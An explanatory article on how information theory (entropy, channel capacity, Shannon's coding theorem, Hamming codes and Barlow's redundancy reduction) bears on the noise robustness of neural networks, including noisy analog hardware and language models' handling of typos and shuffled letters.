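# Noise robustness in neural networks and the information theory behind it

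## Information, redundancy and noise in a neural network

A neural network is a program that learns from examples to turn an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of the flower in it. Its noise robustness is the degree to which the output stays correct when something disturbs the input or the network's own parts. The disturbance may be grain from a camera sensor, a worn-out circuit, or a change someone made to the picture to cause a mistake. Much of the work on robust networks borrows from information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over imperfect lines, which Shannon (1948) founded in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*.

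Work in information theory offers two conflicting approaches to redundancy. Shannon proved that a sender can make a noisy line reliable by adding redundancy, which loosely means surplus structure in the message. Barlow (1961), in *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, suggested that the relays behind the eyes and ears remove redundancy. Barlow was a physiologist writing about animals, but researchers have applied both ideas to artificial networks. Dietterich and Bakiri, in *Solving Multiclass Learning Problems via Error-Correcting Output Codes*, gave every class a codeword with extra digits, so that a classifier can get a few digits wrong and still choose the right class. Other researchers train networks to compress their internal signals, hoping that this will make the networks more robust. How far the two approaches disagree depends a good deal on what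 each means by redundancy and where the noise enters.

### Entropy and mutual information

Suppose a source emits symbols x with probabilities p(x). Its entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

the average uncertainty about the next symbol, in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a two-headed coin has none. One of Shannon's examples is a source of four letters, A, B, C and D, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which comes to 1.75 bits per letter. The figure has a practical meaning. Write A as 0, B as 10, C as 110 and D as 111, and a long message costs 1.75 binary digits per letter on average. No lossless code can do better.

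Conditional entropy, H(X|Y), is the uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. Shannon gave the example of a line that carries 1,000 binary digits a second, with 0s and 1s equally likely, and flips one digit in a hundred at random. A receiver who sees a 0 can be 99% sure that the sender sent a 0. The remaining uncertainty is 0.081 bits per digit.

Mutual information is the difference between the two, or how many bits one variable tells about another:

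I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

On Shannon's line the mutual information is 1 − 0.081 = 0.919 bits per digit, or 919 bits a second. This is less than the 990 digits that arrive correctly each second, because the receiver does not know which ten are wrong. Shannon also considered a line so noisy that its output is as random as a coin toss. Half the digits are still correct by chance, so counting correct digits would give a rate of 500 bits a second, but the mutual information is zero. Accuracy is misleading in the same way for a classifier that is right half the time on two equally common classes.

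In information theory, a channel is anything that turns a sent signal into a received one with some probability of error. Its capacity is the largest mutual information that any choice of input can achieve, which is 0.919 bits per digit for the line above. Capacity matters because Shannon's coding theorem shows that messages can be sent at any rate below it with as few errors as desired.

### What redundancy is, and two things it is not

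Redundancy is 1 minus the ratio of entropy to capacity, both measured over the same time or number of symbols. Barlow described it as the fraction of the channel's capacity that the message leaves unused. Each letter in Shannon's four-letter source could carry 2 bits if all four were equally likely, but it carries 1.75 bits on average, so the source's redundancy is 12.5%. Shannon estimated the redundancy of ordinary English at roughly 50%, counting structure over distances of up to about eight letters.

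Because redundancy is defined as a ratio, it can change while the message stays the same. A nerve fibre that either fires or stays silent in each short time slot has a capacity of 1 bit per slot if it may fire in half the slots. A message of 0.4 bits per slot then has a redundancy of 60%, the share of capacity it leaves unused. If the fibre may fire in only one slot out of ten, its capacity drops to 0.47 bits per slot, and the same message has a redundancy of only 15%. Barlow had this kind of saving in mind, where capacity falls but the information is kept.

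Noise makes redundancy a confusing term because the amount depends on which capacity a code is measured against. Engineers who say that a code adds redundancy are comparing it with what its symbols could carry on a noiseless line. By that measure, a code running at the full capacity of Shannon's noisy line would still carry 8.1% less information than its digits could carry without noise, and that spare capacity is used to correct errors. The same code has no redundancy when measured against the noisy line's own capacity. Barlow avoided the question in 1961 by assuming noiseless pathways.

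Repetition is the simplest form of redundancy, but a message can be redundant without it. Sending every digit three times gives a redundancy of two thirds. Another method is to send three independent random binary digits, then a fourth that makes the number of 1s even. The fourth digit does not copy any of the others, but the block carries 3 bits in four digits, a redundancy of 25%. Flipping any single digit makes the number of 1s odd, which reveals the error. English also has this kind of redundancy, because some letter pairs, such as TH, are common and others, such as XP, are rare.

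Some redundancy also can't be detected by examining units one at a time. If two units each fire half the time and always agree, each has 1 bit of entropy, the maximum for a unit that either fires or doesn't, but the pair carries only 1 bit when it could carry 2. In *Redundancy reduction revisited*, Barlow (2001) called this hidden redundancy, to distinguish it from manifest redundancy, which shows in the unequal frequencies of single symbols. He warned that overlooking hidden redundancy can badly distort estimates of probability.

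Redundant information is different from irrelevant information. In a photograph of a tulip, the arrangement of pebbles in the background may be unpredictable, so that it has high entropy and little redundancy, yet it is useless for naming the flower. Two identical copies of the label would both be relevant, but the second would be redundant. Removing redundancy is reversible in principle, since the original can be rebuilt from the shorter version, whereas discarding the pebbles loses them permanently. Barlow complained that readers kept confusing the two. The distinction matters for networks because a classifier has to discard much of the information in its input, whether or not it also removes redundancy. Its answer among ten classes can hold at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits.

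### Three places to put the channel

A neural network receives its input as a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives, applies a fixed nonlinear function to each sum, and passes the results to the next layer. A classifier usually has one unit per class in its last layer and chooses the class with the highest value. Training adjusts the weights until the network classifies most of the known examples correctly. No layer can restore information about the input that an earlier layer has lost, so anything that protects the signal has to act before the loss.

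Nothing in this description says where the channel is. Researchers have put it in at least three places.

The most familiar choice treats the world and the sensor as the channel and the network as the decoder. If the message is the class "tulip", light, weather and camera turn it into one of a vast number of possible pictures, and the network has to recover the class from the picture. *Sparse mean localization by information theory* (2017) draws this comparison for data analysis in general: a truth in nature corresponds to many possible data sets, much as a message corresponds to many possible received signals. In Shannon's setting an engineer can design the encoder, but here nobody can, so the network must rely on the redundancy natural images already have. They appear to have plenty. Barlow cites an experiment by Kersten, who asked people to fill in missing pixels and estimated from their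 success that natural images are around 50–75% redundant.

Even within this picture, the boundary between channel and decoder can be drawn in different places. Dietterich and Bakiri count the training examples and the learning algorithm as part of the channel, since a small sample or a poor learner also garbles the class. Their decoder is only the final step, which picks the codeword nearest to the network's output.

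Each layer can instead be treated as a channel, with the numbers entering it as the signal sent and the numbers leaving it as the signal received. An ordinary trained network is deterministic, so the same input always gives the same values. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) point out in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that if the network's activation functions rise smoothly and never level off, the mutual information between input X and layer T is infinite for continuous inputs and equals the entropy of the input for discrete ones. With 4,096 equally likely inputs, every layer carries 12 bits for practically any weights, because arbitrarily fine decimal places can keep all the inputs distinct. Mutual information therefore measures nothing about learning unless one specifies how small a difference between values counts.

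Goldfeld and colleagues settled this by adding Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise to every hidden unit. Mutual information then roughly equals the logarithm of the number of groups of inputs that can still be told apart despite the noise. For a unit with four equally likely inputs, that is 2 bits if all four outputs are distinguishable. If three of them are so close that the noise makes them indistinguishable, the mutual information falls to about 0.81 bits. The added noise need not make the network less accurate. On handwritten digits, a network with noise of standard deviation 0.05 made 50 errors on average, as many as the noiseless one. At 0.2 it made 86, and at 0.5 about 2,200.

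In the remaining picture the hardware itself is noisy. Some experimental chips store weights as electrical conductances and multiply by letting current flow through them, which saves energy but makes every product approximate. *ASSERT* (2026), a study of image generators on such chips, fits this model to measurements from several of them:

y = x(W + ε_W) + ε_Y

Here x is the layer's input, W the stored weights, ε_W the error in the weights, and ε_Y the error in the chip's readout of the result. The weight error grows with the size of the weight. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (Chowdhury, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar model with constants from a 64-core chip. With those constants, the weight error has a standard deviation of about 1.4% of the largest weight in a column for weights near zero,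 and about 12% for the largest weight itself.

Digital chips fail more rarely and less smoothly. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated permanent faults in a data-centre graphics processor, the kind of chip that trains large language models, by fixing single logic signals at 0 or 1. When the chip gave wrong results without warning, about half of the corrupted values had become zero. Single-bit flips made up less than 40% of the rest, and the errors recurred at regular intervals in memory. A noise model that flips each bit independently, as on Shannon's example line, would therefore be a poor description of this hardware's errors.

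### Kinds of disturbance

Input noise is already in the signal when it reaches the network, while internal noise arises in the network's units, weights or hardware. Which remedies can work depends on the kind of noise. For example, running ten copies of a network on separate chips and taking a majority vote can correct an error caused by one faulty chip, provided the chips fail independently. The vote doesn't help if the input is a grainy photograph, because identical copies will all make the same mistake on it.

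Shannon distinguished distortion, which changes a given signal the same way every time, from noise, which involves chance. A receiver can undo distortion as long as no two signals come out the same. By these definitions, the permanent faults that Tung and colleagues simulated are distortion once a particular chip has them, and the distortion is irreversible where they turn many different values into zero. Chance determines which chip has which fault, so running the same calculation again on that chip may repeat the error.

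Salt-and-pepper noise randomly turns scattered pixels of an image black or white. *What's the relationship between CNNs and communication systems?* (2020) describes a test with this noise on 3,670 flower photographs in five categories. The loss of accuracy evidently depends on more than the amount of noise. At the same overall signal-to-noise ratio, noise concentrated in one region lowered accuracy more than noise spread across the image, just as a communication line makes more errors when bursts of interference cluster together.

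An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to cause an error, and the altered input is an adversarial example. If a classifier f gives the correct label y to an input x, an adversarial example is x + δ, where the size of δ is at most a chosen limit ε and f(x + δ) differs from y. For example, suppose an attacker has a photograph of a tulip in which pixel brightness runs from 0 to 255. The attacker works out whether brightening or darkening each pixel would lower the network's score for "tulip", then shifts each pixel a few levels in that direction. If the attack succeeds, the network outputs "rose", although a person still sees the same tulip.

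A change chosen by an attacker may be smaller than salt-and-pepper noise by any ordinary measure. It also doesn't fit Shannon's model, which treats noise as a random variable with fixed probabilities. Mutual information is an average, so it is barely affected by a harmful pattern that random noise would produce once in a billion trials, even though an attacker can pick that pattern every time.

### What counts as a design goal

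Calling a network robust requires specifying a noise model, a measure of error and a budget. *Neural Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2018) gives a clear example. An encoder turns an image into m binary digits, a channel corrupts some of them, and a decoder rebuilds the image. The error is the distance between the original and rebuilt images, and the budget is m. If the channel has no noise, the best plan is to compress the image as far as possible, but a noisy channel usually requires a longer message, with extra digits that let the decoder recover from errors.

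Barlow considered different resources: the number of nerve fibres, the number of time slots per second, and above all the average number of impulses, which he thought a relay could reduce. Handling errors on faulty digital chips requires duplicated work, which Tung and colleagues put at twice the computation to detect a silent error by comparison and three times to correct it by majority vote. Chowdhury and colleagues use extra energy instead. They use exact digital hardware for the parts of a language model that handle every input, typically 5–6% of its parameters, and for the specialised sub-networks most sensitive to noise. They run the rest on the analog chip.

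When an attacker chooses the noise, the noise model is a set of permitted changes, such as those that alter no pixel value by more than ε. The model assigns no probabilities to these changes, so the natural error measure is the share of images that the network misclassifies under at least one of them.

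## How a code makes a noisy channel reliable

Shannon's coding theorem shows that codes can make errors on a noisy line as rare as desired at any transmission rate below the line's capacity. Sending every digit several times also reduces errors, but each extra copy slows the message, so repetition can make errors vanish only as the rate falls to zero.

### What capacity measures

Shannon's example line carries 1,000 digits a second but only 919 bits of information. He accounted for the missing 81 bits by imagining an observer who sees both the digits sent and the digits received, and who tells the receiver over a separate line which digits to change. About ten digits a second are wrong, and specifying ten positions among 1,000 takes about 8 bits per position. Shannon proved that the observer's line needs a capacity of 81 bits a second to correct practically all the errors.

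Capacity is the largest mutual information over all choices of input. For a line that flips each digit independently with probability p, equal numbers of 0s and 1s are the best choice, and

C = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The capacity is 0.919 bits per digit at 1% errors, 0.71 at 5%, 0.53 at 10% and zero at 50%. A line that flips every digit has a capacity of 1 bit per digit, because the receiver can flip them all back.

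Using the symbols equally often isn't always best. Another of Shannon's channels has three symbols. Noise never affects one of them, but it sometimes turns the other two into each other. If each of those two is swapped one time in ten, the capacity is 1.29 bits per symbol. To reach it, the sender uses the noise-free symbol about 41% of the time and each of the others about 30%.

### The theorem and its proof

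Suppose a source produces H bits a second and the channel has capacity C. If H is no greater than C, some code can deliver the message with as few errors as desired. If H is greater than C, every code leaves the receiver with at least H − C bits a second of uncertainty. Sending 1,000 message digits a second down the example line therefore leaves at least 81 bits a second in doubt, and sending them without a code leaves exactly that much. The only way to reduce this uncertainty is to send fewer message digits a second. This converse follows from the definition of capacity, since less uncertainty would mean more mutual information than the maximum. Wolfowitz proved in 1957 the stronger result that, above capacity, the chance of decoding a block correctly falls towards zero as blocks get longer.

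Shannon proved the positive half by averaging the error probability over randomly chosen codes, without constructing a good one.

1. Divide the transmission into blocks of n digits, where n is large. There are 2^n possible blocks.
2. In nearly every block, noise flips about 1% of the digits. A received block therefore has about 2^(0.081n) plausible causes, namely the blocks that differ from it in about 1% of places.
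3. To send R bits per digit, the sender needs 2^(Rn) codewords, one for each possible message. Pick them at random from the 2^n blocks, and give the receiver the list.
4. The receiver looks for a codeword among the plausible causes. The right one is almost certainly there. The expected number of wrong ones is the number of plausible causes times the share of all blocks that are codewords:

2^(0.081n) × 2^(Rn) / 2^n = 2^((R − 0.919)n)

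5. If R is below 0.919, the exponent is negative, so the expected number of wrong codewords shrinks towards zero as n grows.

Since the average random code makes very few errors, at least one code must do as well as the average. Shannon pointed out that almost all of them are close to ideal. Even so, nobody could write down a series of codes approaching the ideal, except in trivial and limiting cases, and he suspected a link with the difficulty of explicitly constructing a sequence that looks random. A random code is also impractical because the receiver has to search an enormous list. Engineers took decades to find codes that come close to capacity and are practical to decode. With very long blocks, low-density parity-check codes now work within about 0.1% of the theoretical minimum signal power for a channel with Gaussian noise.

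### Repetition, Hamming's code and longer blocks

The distance between two codewords is the number of places in which they differ. A code's minimum distance is the smallest distance between any two of its codewords. With a minimum distance of 3, a block with one wrong digit is still closer to the original codeword than to any other, so choosing the nearest codeword corrects the error. In general, a minimum distance of d lets the receiver correct up to (d − 1)/2 errors per block, rounded down. A single parity digit, which keeps the number of 1s even, gives a minimum distance of only 2, which is too small to locate an error.

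Threefold repetition has two codewords, 000 and 111, at distance 3. A majority vote fails only if noise flips at least two of the three copies, which at 1% errors happens with probability

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03%.

The price is a rate of 1/3.

Shannon's paper includes a more economical code, found by a method due to Hamming. Each block has seven places. Places 3, 5, 6 and 7 hold the message, and the other three hold parity digits:

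- Place 4 makes the number of 1s in places 4, 5, 6 and 7 even.
- Place 2 does the same for places 2, 3, 6 and 7.
- Place 1 does the same for places 1, 3, 5 and 7.

The message 1011 becomes 0110011. Suppose noise flips the sixth digit, so that 0110001 arrives. The receiver counts the 1s in the three groups again and finds that the counts are odd, odd and even. Writing 1 for odd and 0 for even gives 110, which is 6 in binary, the position of the error.

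The code's 16 codewords have a minimum distance of 3, the same as the repetition code, but its rate is 4/7 rather than 1/3. It fails if noise flips two or more digits in a block, because the parity checks then point to a third digit that was correct. If noise flips each digit with a probability of 1%, this happens in about 0.2% of blocks.

Both codes waste capacity because their blocks are short. The line gets 1% of digits wrong on average, but a single error in a block of seven is 14%, and the code needs enough parity digits to locate it. In longer blocks, the share of wrong digits usually stays closer to 1%. A block of 1,000 digits has ten errors on average and more than 20 only about 0.15% of the time. There are roughly 2^138 ways to place up to 20 errors, so telling them all apart takes at least 138 parity digits. If the sender uses 150, each covering a random selection of the message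 digits, the chance that some wrong pattern of up to 20 errors also fits the parity checks is about 1 in 4,000. Such a block carries 850 message digits and fails about 0.2% of the time, no more often than a Hamming block that carries four.

The advantage is easiest to see for a message of 850 digits on the example line:

| Code | Rate | Digits sent | Chance of any error in the message |
|---|---|---|---|
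| None | 1 | 850 | over 99.9% |
| Threefold repetition | 1/3 | 2,550 | 22% |
| Hamming's seven-digit code | 4/7 | 1,491 | 35% |
| Random parity checks, 1,000-digit block | 0.85 | 1,000 | 0.2% |

More copies make repetition more reliable but lower the rate. With five copies, the error per digit drops to 0.001% and the rate to 1/5. In the long code, each parity digit helps protect hundreds of message digits. However, its decoder, in this simple form, would have to search through more than 10^41 error patterns.

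The long code also fails on a small fraction of random error patterns. If an opponent chooses which digits to flip, the number of errors the code is guaranteed to correct depends on its minimum distance, and capacity is defined differently.

### What the theorem takes for granted

Shannon assumed that the probabilities of the noise are known. His receiver picks the message most likely to have produced the signal it receives, which requires knowing how probable each error is. Designers of neural networks rarely know these probabilities. The training examples contain whatever noise was present when they were collected, and a new camera or a new kind of user can change that noise.

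The theorem also requires long blocks, so the receiver has to wait before decoding. Shannon explained that this delay allows a large sample of noise to affect the signal before the receiver makes any judgement. Although a photograph has thousands of pixels, fog or camera shake affects all of them together, so for that kind of noise one photograph is closer to a single sample than to thousands. A classifier usually has to answer after seeing only that photograph.

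When the noise is in the input, the network's designer cannot freely choose the encoder. This is probably the most serious departure from Shannon's setting, because all the gains in the table come from placing codewords so that noise seldom turns one into another. The designer can still choose how to represent the classes and the signals inside the network.

The last condition is that all the noise is on the line and the encoder and decoder work perfectly. A network on ordinary digital hardware nearly meets this condition, but one on an analog chip does not, because its decoder is itself noisy.

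A classifier has an easier task than Shannon's receiver in one respect. Choosing among ten classes takes about 3.3 bits, which is probably far less than a moderately noisy photograph can carry. When a network misclassifies such a photograph, limited channel capacity is therefore unlikely to be the reason.

### Redundancy that fits the noise

Shannon remarked that redundancy has to suit the particular structure of the noise, and this applies even where the theorem's conditions fail.

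Shannon presented Hamming's code for an artificial channel that flips either one digit or none in each block of seven, with all eight outcomes equally likely. The code corrects every error on this channel, and its rate equals the channel's capacity of (7 − log₂ 8)/7 = 4/7 bits per digit. On the line that flips each digit independently with 1% probability, the same code sometimes fails and uses less than two thirds of the capacity. If the noise always flipped two digits in a block, the code would never correct them.

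The order of the digits can matter even when the amount of redundancy stays the same. To send 10 with threefold repetition, one can transmit 111000 or 101010. Suppose a burst of noise flips the first two digits. The first version arrives as 001000, which the majority vote turns into 00. The second arrives as 011010, and the vote still gives 10.

The kinds of typing errors people make depend on their keyboard and input software. Many people type Chinese by spelling out the sound of a word, so a typo can produce an entirely different character. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) points out that most robustness tests focus on English and pay little attention to errors specific to Japanese input.

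### Redundancy already in the message

Shannon also remarked that redundancy already present in the source usually helps against noise if the receiver uses it. His example was the telegraph. Efficient coding could have saved about half the transmission time for English text, but telegraph companies left most of the redundancy in, so readers could still work out the message from context when noise corrupted a sizeable fraction of the letters.

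If English had no redundancy, every string of letters would be a sensible text, and a reader could never notice an error. In 1948 Shannon estimated the redundancy of English at roughly 50%, using several methods that gave similar answers. One was to delete letters from a passage and ask someone to restore them. If a person can restore a text with half its letters missing, its redundancy must be above 50%. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), he had people guess a text letter by letter and put the redundancy at roughly 75%. This estimate counted structure over about 100 letters, while the 1948 estimate counted it over about eight.

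These percentages give a rough idea of how much noise English could withstand. Shannon thought that sensible English sequences are not too far from a random selection of letter strings, which would make English a fairly good code. If the selection were truly random and the 50% figure were right, a perfect reader could cope with random replacement of about 31% of all letters and spaces. Real readers and real English would fall short of this.

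### Language models as receivers

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. In training, it mostly learns the regularities that make text redundant, so it should be a good receiver in Shannon's sense.

In an early test, Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023), in *Unnatural Error Correction*, shuffled the letters inside words and asked models to restore the original sentences. They used 418 passages from news stories of March to August 2023, which the models were unlikely to have memorised. They scored each model by how much it reduced the edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn a text into the original. With all the letters of every word shuffled, OpenAI's GPT-4 removed over 95% of the distance, GPT-3.5-turbo removed about 73%, and most of the open models did not reduce it.

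When Cao and colleagues also asked questions about the shuffled passages, GPT-4 kept 87.8% of the advantage that an intact passage gave over one filled with random letters. On mathematical word problems, shuffling the question lowered GPT-4's accuracy only from 67% to 64%, but lowered GPT-3.5-turbo's from 53% to 30%. Both models received text with the same redundancy, so the difference must lie in how well each could use it.

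Shuffling is a fairly easy kind of noise to undo, however. It changes only the order of the letters, and the letters of a long word seldom spell any other word. A model could solve much of this task as a series of anagrams, without using the rest of the sentence.

In *Word Form Matters*, Wei, Gao and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the help a model gets from a shuffled word's own letters from the help it gets from context. They took 7,556 samples, each with a shuffled word of at least ten letters whose first and last letters stayed in place, and replaced some or all of the surrounding words with underscores. In three Llama models, with 1, 3 and 70 billion parameters (adjustable weights), they compared the internal signals produced by the shuffled word with those produced by the intact word. With a quarter of the inner letters shuffled, the signals were almost identical by the final layer.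 With all of them shuffled, the similarity reached only about 0.5, where 1 is a perfect match. Removing the context made hardly any difference in either case.

This counts against Shannon's picture of a reader who reconstructs damaged letters from context. If the models used context as he imagined, it should have helped most where the word was hardest to recognise. However, the test can't show whether later words help, because models of this type process text from left to right and the signals at a word can't reflect anything that comes after it. Wei and colleagues also measured signals rather than answers, although they found that a lower similarity usually went with a larger change in the model's predictions.

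When a word is deleted, a model can recover it only from context. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, damaged prompts for five models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They deleted words, replaced them with function words such as "the", shuffled letters inside words, or inserted irrelevant sentences. Deletion and replacement did the most harm, shuffled letters did less, and irrelevant sentences did the least. This fits the finding that models rely mainly on what remains of a word. But a perfect reader would also find deletion harder, because it removes more information, so the ranking alone doesn't show that the models underuse context.

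#### Letters the model never receives

Some of the redundancy may be lost before the text reaches the network. Most language models receive text as tokens, which are often whole words or large parts of words. A single typo can split a familiar word into several unfamiliar tokens, and the model's input does not directly show the letters that the two spellings share.

*Byte Language Models* (2026) compares models that receive text as tokens with models that receive it byte by byte, which for English means letter by letter. On a task that requires swapping letters in a word, the token model with 3 billion parameters was right 18% of the time and the byte model 100%. For replacing one letter with another, the scores were 32% and 100%. These results show that a token model can have trouble using information in a word's spelling, but the tests used clean text, so they don't prove that byte models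 read noisy text better.

#### Familiar and unfamiliar errors

Ordinary typing errors are milder than full shuffling, but they still reduce accuracy. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 18 open models with up to 13 billion parameters in 12 languages. Their program, MulTypo, imitates human typing errors, such as hitting a neighbouring key or swapping two letters typed with different hands. With about one error for every ten words, the models' average scores across the tasks fell by 3.7% to 9.9% of their original values. The largest Gemma model lost the least and the smallest lost the most. All these models are small by 2026 standards, so the figures are a poor guide to the largest commercial systems.

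Errors reduced accuracy more on multi-step reasoning than on simple classification. At a 10% error rate, the Qwen models' accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another hardly changed. At a 70% error rate, their accuracy on school mathematics fell from around 40% to around 27%. The tasks probably differ because a chain of reasoning needs many details to be right, whereas a model can still classify text correctly when several words are lost.

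Zhao and colleagues also compared different kinds of errors on one model, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters. At the 70% rate, it scored 38.8 on mathematics with MulTypo's keyboard-like errors, but only 12.0 with errors that didn't depend on the keyboard layout. They suggest that models cope better with realistic errors because similar ones occur in their training text. If so, this is an accidental case of Shannon's point about fitting the noise. But the evidence is mixed. Errors based on real corrections from Wikipedia's edit history should be the most familiar, yet the model scored only 16.4 with them. Some of those corrections replace a word with one of different meaning, which does more damage than a typing slip. MulTypo also never alters numbers, which could explain part of the gap in mathematics.

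The effect of noise differed between languages. At the 10% rate, the Gemma models lost nothing in English but 11.9% in Russian and 10.6% in Bengali. The Qwen models lost 5.6% in English and 17.5% in Bengali. Zhao and colleagues attribute the pattern to the amount of training text and familiarity with the Latin script. A decoder can only exploit a code it has learned, and these models have learned English best. Languages also differ in redundancy and in how their words are split into tokens, so training data may not fully explain the pattern. Giving the models more worked examples in the prompt improved their scores but did not narrow the gap between clean and noisy text.

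#### Teaching a model to use the redundancy

One possible remedy is to train the model on damaged text. Cao and colleagues further trained the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on Wikipedia articles in which they had swapped neighbouring letters in some words. Although these errors resembled ordinary typing slips, the training helped the model restore much more heavily shuffled words, as long as their first and last letters stayed in place. When every letter could move, training on fully shuffled words worked better.

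The clearest demonstration comes from number sequences, where the amount of redundancy is easy to see. Garg and Beck trained a small network (4 million parameters) to continue sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8. In a sequence with constant steps, any two correct numbers and their positions determine all the others, so a list of 40 to 140 numbers is almost entirely redundant. Although the network saw only undamaged sequences in training, it continued half of the test sequences correctly when 40% of the numbers were missing or wrong.

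A perfect decoder should tolerate far more damage, since a list of 40 numbers still contains four correct ones when 90% are damaged. Garg and Beck then trained the network further on sequences with half the numbers damaged. The damage it could tolerate at 50% accuracy rose from 40% to 90%, while its accuracy on clean sequences fell only from 99.9% to 99.7%. The sequences already contained enough redundancy, but the original network had not learned to use it.

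Training with heavy damage reduced accuracy on clean sequences, to 92.2% at 70% damage and 60% at 90%. Results were less consistent for natural language than for arithmetic. Training on damaged text generally helped the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, most clearly when the answer had to come from a given passage, but the best amount of damage varied with the task and the type of error.

Detecting damage turned out to be much easier than repairing it, as with a single parity digit. A simple classifier could tell damaged prompts from clean ones almost perfectly using the internal signals of the five larger models. Predicting whether the model would answer a damaged prompt wrongly was harder. Using only the signals after the first layer, the classifier ranked a random failure as riskier than a random success 78% of the time on average. Garg and Beck propose using these predictions to request cleaner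 copies of the riskiest prompts. Flagging the riskiest 10% caught between 16% and 33% of all failures, depending on the model and the kind of damage.

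## Barlow's redundancy reduction and his later correction

Redundancy helped telegram readers recover from errors. In the 1950s Attneave and Barlow considered the opposite case, a pathway with little noise and very repetitive input, and argued that the senses should remove redundancy. Barlow withdrew part of this argument in 2001, but some recent work still presents the original version.

### Attneave's guessing game

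Attneave (1954), in *Some Informational Aspects of Visual Perception*, adapted Shannon's guessing game from text to pictures. He divided a simple picture of a black ink bottle on the corner of a brown desk against a white wall into 4,000 cells. Six people guessed the colour of each cell in turn until they got it right. They made between 13 and 26 errors each, whereas random guessing would produce about 4,000. He estimated that the picture contained between 34 and 156 bits out of a possible 6,340, which makes it at least 97.5% redundant.

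Errors were most likely where the colour changed, and especially where an edge changed direction. Attneave drew a recognisable sleeping cat by joining 38 points of greatest curvature with straight lines. He suggested that a major function of perception is to remove some of this redundancy and describe the scene more concisely. He wrote that an engineer would face the same problem when sending pictures as compactly as possible over a "practically noise-free channel".

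### The 1961 hypothesis

Barlow turned the idea into the precise hypothesis that sensory relays recode messages to reduce their redundancy while losing comparatively little information. By relays he meant, loosely, the places where neurons pass sensory signals to other neurons, from the retina to the cortex. He compared a relay to a newspaper editor, who leaves out the fact that the sun set last night because readers already know it.

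To measure redundancy, Barlow needed the capacity of a nerve pathway. For F fibres with R time slots per second and an average of I impulses per second in each fibre, it is

C = −FR [(I/R) log₂(I/R) + (1 − I/R) log₂(1 − I/R)]

The ratio I/R is the share of slots that contain an impulse. Real fibres usually fire in fewer than half the slots, so lowering the average rate lowers the capacity. Barlow assumed that a relay can vary only this rate, so the hypothesis reduces to a claim about saving impulses.

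His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Physical stimuli have regularities, so some sensory messages are much more common than others.
2. A relay can adapt to how often each message has occurred in the past.
3. If it gives common messages outputs with few impulses and keeps the expensive outputs for rare messages, the average firing rate falls.
4. As long as different inputs still produce different outputs, the information stays the same. Capacity has fallen, so redundancy has fallen too.
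5. The new code helps the animal learn. It reflects which events are common, and an animal looking for the cause of a reward can start with events that occur about as often as the reward.
6. Relays therefore probably use codes of this kind.

The steps about capacity are arithmetic and hold for any noiseless pathway of the kind Barlow described, but the biological steps are less certain. Barlow presented no experimental evidence in 1961 and called his assumptions oversimple and unproved. He derived testable predictions, such as weaker responses to usual stimuli and a code that changes when the stimuli do. He also saw that recoding would hinder some tasks. For example, controlling pupil size seems to require the average light level, which a redundancy-reducing code tends to subtract.

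The first assumption on Barlow's list, that sensory pathways are noiseless, is the important one for robustness. He knew that impulses can arrive at irregular times and that transmission between neurons can fail. He left out this internal noise because his hypothesis concerned regularities in the stimuli, and he thought noise might obscure the issue. A noiseless pathway has no errors to correct, so removing redundancy does not make the message less reliable. The 1961 hypothesis therefore does not predict whether a recoded message would survive internal noise.

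### A factorial code for two neurons

Such recoding ideally produces a factorial code, whose elements are statistically independent. *Learning Factorial Codes by Predictability Minimization* defines a binary factorial code as one in which the probability of an input is the product of the probabilities of its code symbols.

Barlow illustrated recoding with two input fibres, A and B, and two output fibres, X and Y. There are four possible inputs and four possible outputs, so there are 24 ways to pair them without losing information. The cheapest code gives the commonest input to the output with no impulses and the rarest input to the output with two. That leaves two codes, which differ only in the roles of X and Y. In one of Barlow's cases, both inputs are fairly infrequent and B almost never fires without A. With illustrative percentages, the code looks like this:

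| Input | Share of time slots | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Neither fires | 72% | Neither fires |
| A and B | 18% | X only |
| A only | 8% | Y only |
| B only | 2% | X and Y |

The input fibres A and B are far from independent. A fires in 26% of all slots, but in 90% of the slots in which B fires. Output fibre X repeats B and fires in 20% of slots. Output fibre Y fires whenever A and B differ, which happens in 10% of slots. X and Y fire together in 2% of slots, exactly the 20% of 10% expected if they were independent, so the output code is factorial. Barlow pointed out that nobody could understand a fibre like Y by looking at its response to either input alone.

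The average number of impulses per slot falls from 0.46 to 0.30. Both codes carry 1.19 bits per slot, but by Barlow's formula the capacity falls from 1.56 bits to 1.22, so the redundancy drops from about 23% to 2%.

This saving makes the message more vulnerable to internal noise. Suppose noise flips each fibre's signal in 5% of slots, and a receiver who knows all the frequencies picks the most likely message. The receiver gets 8.1% of messages wrong with the original signals and 9.8% with the recoded ones. The difference comes from the slots in which B seems to fire alone. B fires alone so rarely that the receiver does better to assume the impulse is false and neither fibre fired. In the factorial code, the signal on X gives no clue about Y, so the receiver has to accept both as they arrive.

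The percentages in the table happen to allow an exactly factorial code, but most sets of percentages don't. Finding the best code also quickly becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows, since three binary inputs allow 40,320 reversible codes and four allow about 21 trillion. Barlow suggested that the nervous system could deal with small groups of inputs separately and combine the results in later stages.

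Independence is a stronger condition than lack of correlation. A parity digit added to three random digits is uncorrelated with each of them, yet the three together determine it.

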